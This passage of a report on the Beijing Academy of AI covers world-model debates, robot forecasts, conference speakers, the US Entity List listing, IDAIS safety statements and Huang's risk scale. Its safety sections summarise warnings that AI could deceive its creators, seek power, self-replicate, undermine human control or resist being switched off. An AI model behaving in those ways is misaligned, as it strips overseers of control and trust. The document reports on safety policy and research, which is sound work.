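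### What counts as a world model

Wang blamed OpenAI for much of the confusion over the term, because it had described its video generator Sora as a "world simulator". He divided existing models into four groups by what they learn to predict, and proposed a fifth approach for BAAI.

| Approach | Examples | What the model predicts | Wang's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Gemini 3, VLAs | Text about the world | Doesn't understand physical consequences |
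| Pixels | Sora, Seedance | Images and video | Can look real and still break physical laws |
| 3D structure | Marble, from World Labs | The shape of a space | Shape is not the same as physical state |
| Visual representation | LeCun's JEPA models | A compressed version of what the camera sees | Changes in that version are not physical laws |
| BAAI's combination | Physis, Orca | The next physical state | Promising but unproven |

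BAAI wants to combine the language and visual-representation approaches. Its models would compress text, images and other data into one "latent space", an internal code made of numbers. Separate decoders would turn that code into words, pictures or robot actions.

Wang acknowledges that this is close to LeCun's approach. He agrees with LeCun about the limits of language models but wants to keep language because it contains so much of what people know about the physical world, which is a good reason. His criticism of JEPA is weaker because it applies equally to BAAI. Compressing more kinds of data doesn't guarantee that the resulting representation will follow physical laws either.

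Emu3 is also hard to place in this scheme. It predicts tokens that a decoder turns into pixels, much like the models Wang says are not true world models, yet BAAI has called it a world model since 2024. Wang told Dong that the early Emu models lacked sound and action, and that physical constraints were a new problem. In early 2026, Huang was still arguing that next-token prediction, applied to every kind of data, was the route to general AI. The two positions are compatible if a token can stand for a physical state, but they differ in emphasis.

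Fei-Fei Li, whose company World Labs makes Marble, divides world models into renderers, simulators and planners. Wang said that her scheme had its own logic but his was more general, according to 郭 (2026), in *智源大会最清醒的一句话*, an article on the technology site 钛媒体. He thought the two might eventually merge. Li classifies models by what they are for, while Wang classifies them by what they predict.

The disagreement with robot companies has more practical consequences. When people say VLAs are finished, Wang replies that "VLA is the present, and world models are the future". He said VLAs are already useful for narrow jobs but react slowly, generalise poorly and struggle with long tasks.

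Wang He's company Galbot proposes a "world action model" that combines a vision-language-action (VLA) model with a world model and learns from labelled robot data and unlabelled first-person video. Wang Zhongyuan objects that joining video to actions does not by itself make a true world model.

Galbot and Wang also disagree about data. Galbot relies heavily on simulation and says a billion simulated frames were enough for its robots to grasp unfamiliar objects in the real world. Wang considers simulation necessary but doubts it is accurate enough to be the main source of data. He expects more from ordinary video, which is plentiful.

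*WAIC观察｜都在谈世界模型，说的是一回事吗？* (韦, 2026) reports an experience that supports Wang's caution. Zhang Lihua of Fudan University said his team had trained robots that worked perfectly in a commercial simulator but failed in the real world. The simulator turned out not to conserve momentum. However, Zhang built a better simulator in response, and he doubts that a model can learn reliable physics from video alone.

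Wei also found that companies tend to define world models to fit their own products. One investor described a robot firm that emphasised its applications early in the year and was talking about world models three months later. BAAI's definition also favours the research it has chosen, although it has no product to sell.

A shared test would help more than another definition. In June 2026 Wang said BAAI was preparing such a test and expected to publish the framework in the second half of the year. According to 郭, the test starts with opening fridges, washing machines and microwaves, which need different movements for the same instruction. It also covers everyday knowledge, such as not putting a metal bowl in a microwave. In early December it was unclear whether BAAI had published any of it.

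### Wang's forecasts for robots

In June 2024 Wang told China Electronics News that humanoid robots were at least three to five years away from factories or homes. Hardware took years to improve while AI models improved monthly, and robotics had no large shared dataset like ImageNet, the image collection that helped start modern computer vision. He warned that the field might slump in the next few years but said researchers should keep going. He also said agents could become the breakthrough use of large models. That forecast came true quickly, and by 2026 he was pointing to the boom in AI coding.

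His timetable for factories was too cautious, at least for simple work. By June 2026 Galbot had robots on a production line at the battery maker CATL and in more than 100 unstaffed shops, though Guo doesn't say how many were humanoids. The slump hadn't begun by then. China had about 230 start-ups in embodied AI, and Galbot alone had raised 7 billion yuan.

Wang's 2026 forecast was about more general abilities. He compared world models to deep learning in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT, but thought they might reach a similar breakthrough in only three to five years, which would be between 2029 and 2031. He told Qiu that a world model able to serve as a robot's brain could take three years or more.

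Wang He expects to know within two years whether embodied AI can have its ChatGPT moment. He estimates that competing for it takes tens of millions of hours of data and more than 10 billion yuan a year. If that estimate is correct, BAAI's best chance depends on Wang Zhongyuan being right about video.

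## Foreign speakers and AI safety sessions

In 2023, the year before Wang took over, the conference's most famous speakers came from abroad, and several of them warned about AI. Whether foreign guests kept coming is therefore closely tied to whether safety stayed on the programme.

### Who came and who appeared on a screen

Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023) lists three foreign winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, among the speakers: Hinton, LeCun and Joseph Sifakis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. Altman and LeCun spoke by video. Synced describes a mix of virtual and in-person talks but doesn't explain how most of the others took part. Many less famous researchers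 who had built widely used models and datasets did travel to Beijing.

*AI Safety in China #1*, a newsletter from the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI, also lists people from Anthropic and DeepMind among that year's speakers.

| Edition | Best-known guests from abroad | Foreign institutions named | In person or remote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Hinton, LeCun, Sifakis, Altman, Russell, Tegmark | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Midjourney, Berkeley | Altman and LeCun remote; most others not stated | Synced; Concordia AI |
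| 2024 | Individuals not named | OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind, Stanford, Berkeley | Not stated | Synced |
| 2025 | Yoshua Bengio, Richard Sutton | Universities of Montreal and Alberta | Not stated | Beijing Daily |
| 2026 | Whitfield Diffie, Andrew Barto | Meta, Nvidia, Harvard, MIT, Stanford | Diffie in person; Barto not stated | Barchart; 环球网 |

The 2024 conference had fewer foreign celebrities, but the big laboratories still sent speakers. The only Turing laureate Synced names that year is Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Two laureates from abroad gave keynotes in each of 2025 and 2026. BAAI emphasized in its 2026 release that Diffie attended in person but did not say this about Barto, who may have spoken remotely.

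Meta appears in three of the four rows, Anthropic only in 2023, and OpenAI and DeepMind only in 2023 and 2024. This is thin evidence that the leading Western laboratories are withdrawing. 环球网 gave Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT as examples from more than 20 international institutions in 2026, so others may also have come. Beijing Daily's short report on 2025 doesn't list companies.

### The Entity List

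On 25 March 2025, ten weeks before the seventh conference, the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. BAAI was one of 80 organisations from several countries added that day, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025). It was in a group of 12, with 11 in China and one in Taiwan.

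In the official notice, which The Cipher Brief reproduced, the US government gives joint reasons for listing BAAI and a second organisation, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. It accuses both of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items to support China's military modernisation, and says "these entities" developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence. Because the accusation is joint, it is unclear whether the government thinks BAAI worked on chips or only on models. The stated reasons don't identify any model, purchase or military customer.

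BAAI said it was shocked that the United States had listed a "private non-profit scientific research institution", and called the decision wrong and without factual basis, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The description "private" is questionable because the institute has government backing. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reported that BAAI also argued that its research was open to the public and that it had taken part in international dialogues on AI safety.

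Neither argument directly refutes the accusation, because an army can download an open model like anyone else, and an institute can publish most of its work while doing some of it privately. But BAAI can't rebut evidence that the US government hasn't published.

The listing means that suppliers need an American licence to send BAAI any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* describes the same requirement for Zhipu, which the US had listed that January. The rule applies to re-exports from other countries as well as direct sales. The listing will also be hard to reverse, because a committee from several US departments can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one (Federal Register, 2025).

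The listing doesn't ban Americans from attending a BAAI conference or speaking at one. US export rules also generally exclude published research and openly available code. Unpublished technical details are more sensitive, so a company's lawyers might well tell its researchers not to go. This could plausibly have reduced attendance, but nobody has shown that it did.

The speaker lists give only weak support to the idea that the listing discouraged some laboratories. Anthropic was already missing from Synced's 2024 list, nine months before the listing. Meta and Nvidia were on 环球网's list more than a year after it, and Diffie, an American, came in person, so the listing didn't keep all American companies or scientists away.

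### From superintelligence to secure agents

The 2023 conference included a full-day forum on AI safety, which Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated. Altman opened it by calling on countries to agree on common standards and find ways to verify that others were developing powerful AI safely. He also wanted researchers to share their safety findings across borders. His technical suggestions included "scalable oversight", in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

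Tegmark argued for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. He thought this should be easier than neuroscience. A brain researcher can record only a few neurons at a time, but an AI researcher can measure every neuron and connection in a network, and change any of them without ethical worries. Tegmark hoped the work would eventually lead to systems guaranteed to be trustworthy.

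Russell and Yao discussed how AI could take everyone's interests into account and how countries could cooperate before an arms race began. Huang, who still ran BAAI at the time, spoke about the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than people. He said researchers knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion.

Hinton ended the conference with its most pessimistic argument. He now expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to arrive sooner than he had thought. He argued that such systems would learn to deceive people, and that one good enough at it could get people to act for it. He saw a small advantage in the fact that people build AI, since it may lack the aggression that evolution gave humans. But he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something more intelligent.

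LeCun disagreed at the same conference. He expected future systems to be controllable because their designers would set their goals. The dispute is about whether people can specify those goals well enough, and whether a system that learns to plan will keep pursuing them.

In 2024 some of the most striking warnings came from Chinese companies. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), the heads of four language-model start-ups discussed safety at the conference, probably in their panel with Wang. Baichuan's chief executive compared general AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's said a model might have intentions of its own. Zhipu's chief executive pointed to the safety commitments his company had signed in Seoul that May, and ModelBest's was concerned about security once models reached robots and users.

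Beijing Daily names Bengio and Sutton as the keynote speakers in 2025 but doesn't summarise their arguments. Bengio, a leading advocate of AI safety, has called publicly for a ban on AI that deceives its creators or seeks power, so a warning about agents would fit his record. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Developers use this method to train many agents, and AI safety advocates worry about it.

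In 2026 Diffie spoke about security and trust as agents spread. He helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and check each other's digital signatures. Agents that make purchases or sign contracts for people raise a similar problem, because the other side has to know whom an agent represents and what it may do. Huang and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, discussed the risks of deploying agents on a large scale. Wang Zhongyuan's panel covered AI that improves itself. Its tone was much more optimistic than Hinton's in 2023. According to BAAI's release, the panelists agreed that "self-evolving" AI might speed up future progress.

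These programmes could mean either that robotics displaced safety or that safety kept its place. In 2026 embodied AI and world models had three forums, and 环球网 counted more than 15 heads of robotics companies valued at around 10 billion yuan. Its closing report doesn't mention a safety forum. But BAAI listed safety among the conference's subjects and gave one of the two foreign keynotes to a security expert, having given one to Bengio the year before.

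The second reading fits the main stage better. Robots gained a lot of space, but the conference was growing, so that space may not have come from safety. The forum record is inconclusive because the reports on 2024 and 2025 don't list every session. The kind of safety under discussion did change. In 2023 the main worry was whether people could control a superintelligence, while the 2026 keynote dealt with making agents secure enough to use.

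If BAAI did cut its safety sessions in 2024, it went against the trend at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's largest AI event. Concordia AI counted 15 safety and governance forums out of 107 there that year, up from 10 out of 133 in 2023. The Zhongguancun Forum, another technology meeting in Beijing, had no safety and governance forums among its AI forums in either year.

### The statements Wang signed

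Outside the conference, Wang's clearest public commitments to safety are two statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS lists him as a signatory of its Beijing statement of March 2024 and its Venice statement of September 2024.

BAAI was a partner in the Beijing meeting, which took place on 10 and 11 March. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counts 24 signatories. They wanted governments and developers to rule out five kinds of AI system:

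- systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- systems that seek power;
- systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- systems that carry out cyberattacks;
- systems that deceive their creators.

These "red lines" apply to what a system can do, even if nobody has used it to cause harm. A developer would therefore have to test for dangerous abilities while building a model, and stop if any appeared. The scientists also proposed measures to keep developers from crossing the lines, and presented the plan to senior Chinese officials the next day. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials were enthusiastic.

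Wang had probably been president for only a few weeks, so the partnership is unlikely to have been his idea. BAAI's founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, had already signed the first IDAIS statement in October 2023. Huang signed in Beijing too, and the announcement of 17 March lists him as the current chairman, so he had replaced Zhang by then.

The Venice signature reveals more about Wang himself, because BAAI wasn't a host and IDAIS doesn't list Huang as a signatory. The statement called safety a "global public good". Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) summarises the statement's three proposals: international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, stronger safety guarantees from developers, and more research on safety and on ways to verify what developers and states claim.

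It is unclear whether Wang signed the next two statements. IDAIS marks only the former diplomat Fu Ying as a signatory of the Shanghai statement of July 2025, but the list must be incomplete, since Hinton, Yao and others helped produce the statement. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names only the four founders of IDAIS among the signatories of the London statement of April 2026. BAAI's role did shrink in one respect, since the partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

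The later statements also show that two of the red lines quickly became practical problems. In Shanghai, the scientists warned that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' control. The London statement, which Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reprints in full, warns that leading models can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Its signatories expected people with very limited means to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year.

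They asked governments and developers to agree on levels of ability that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They considered this especially important for open models, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. For biology, they wanted developers of leading open models to remove the most dangerous material from the training data. These proposals are directly relevant to BAAI because it releases open models, although most of them are too small or specialised to count as leading ones.

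In 2024, Wang signed a call to prohibit AI that improves itself autonomously. On a 2026 panel, he discussed such systems with people who expected them to speed up progress. The call and that expectation are compatible if a person approves each improvement, but BAAI's account of the panel doesn't mention that condition.

### Safety research at BAAI

BAAI does a lot of evaluation, but most of it measures how capable and accurate models are. FlagEval, its testing platform, dates from 2023 and had more than 84,000 questions when Huang presented it that year. By June 2024 BAAI had extended it from language models to models that work with audio and video, and was helping to write an international standard for evaluating large models.

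BAAI's work closest to safety is HalluDial, a test it built with Peking University of whether models invent facts in conversation. The test uses more than 18,000 rounds of dialogue and 140,000 responses. BAAI also worked with Singapore's media and technology regulator, contributing data and models to a foundation there that develops tests for AI. Both efforts are useful, but none of the test sets in Synced's account of 2024 checks for the abilities behind the red lines, such as helping with a cyberattack or deceiving a developer. The safety evaluation that BAAI promised for Emu3 may be an exception.

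*Chinese AISI Counterparts* compares Chinese institutions with the government AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain. It lists BAAI only under international cooperation, but lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory under technical research and evaluations as well. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* similarly finds that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

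Lack of interest in the field doesn't explain this, since Concordia AI found that Chinese institutions published about 18 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in 2024, up from about seven in 2023. BAAI hosted the discussion, but others did most of the research. The evidence that safety lost out to robots is therefore stronger for the institute's own work than for its conference.

### Huang's levels of risk

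Huang has given the most detailed account of AI risk of anyone in BAAI's leadership. He presented a risk scale at the 2024 conference and returned to it in 2026, in his closing speech to the neuroscience forum. The scale starts at zero, followed by five levels. 环球网 summarised the 2026 version.

| Level | What AI can do | Main risk or consequence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thinks less well than people | People misuse or abuse it | Past |
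| 1 | Thinks better than people | People must choose between giving up effort and "rational trust" | Now |
| 2 | Has a body that outperforms people | People can't control it physically | Around 2035 |
| 3 | Combines perception and thought, and becomes conscious | "Rise of the machines" | Not given |
| 4 | Becomes aware of itself | Humans may become an inferior species | Not given |
| 5 | Goes beyond human knowledge and the design of the brain | May explore the universe alone | Not given |

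The scale is easy to follow and treats robots as a separate safety problem. But it places misuse at Level 0, which Huang considers past, while the London statement describes misuse as urgent because models have become more capable. The higher levels also depend on consciousness, although a system could deceive people or resist being switched off without being conscious. The Beijing red lines don't require anyone to decide whether a system is conscious. Logogram found the same confusion in a 2021 paper Huang co-wrote, which used "consciousness" both for a useful ability to learn and for a dangerous tendency to escape control.

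Long before he devised the scale, Huang wrote in 2015 about machines that could surpass the human brain, and said it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils". In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By mid-2025 he preferred to speed up defences, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp.

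BAAI is now working on robot and world models meant to give machines the physical abilities that Huang places at Level 2, where he expects people to lose physical control. He has said people should invest as much in dealing with the risks as in development, but he doubted that they would.
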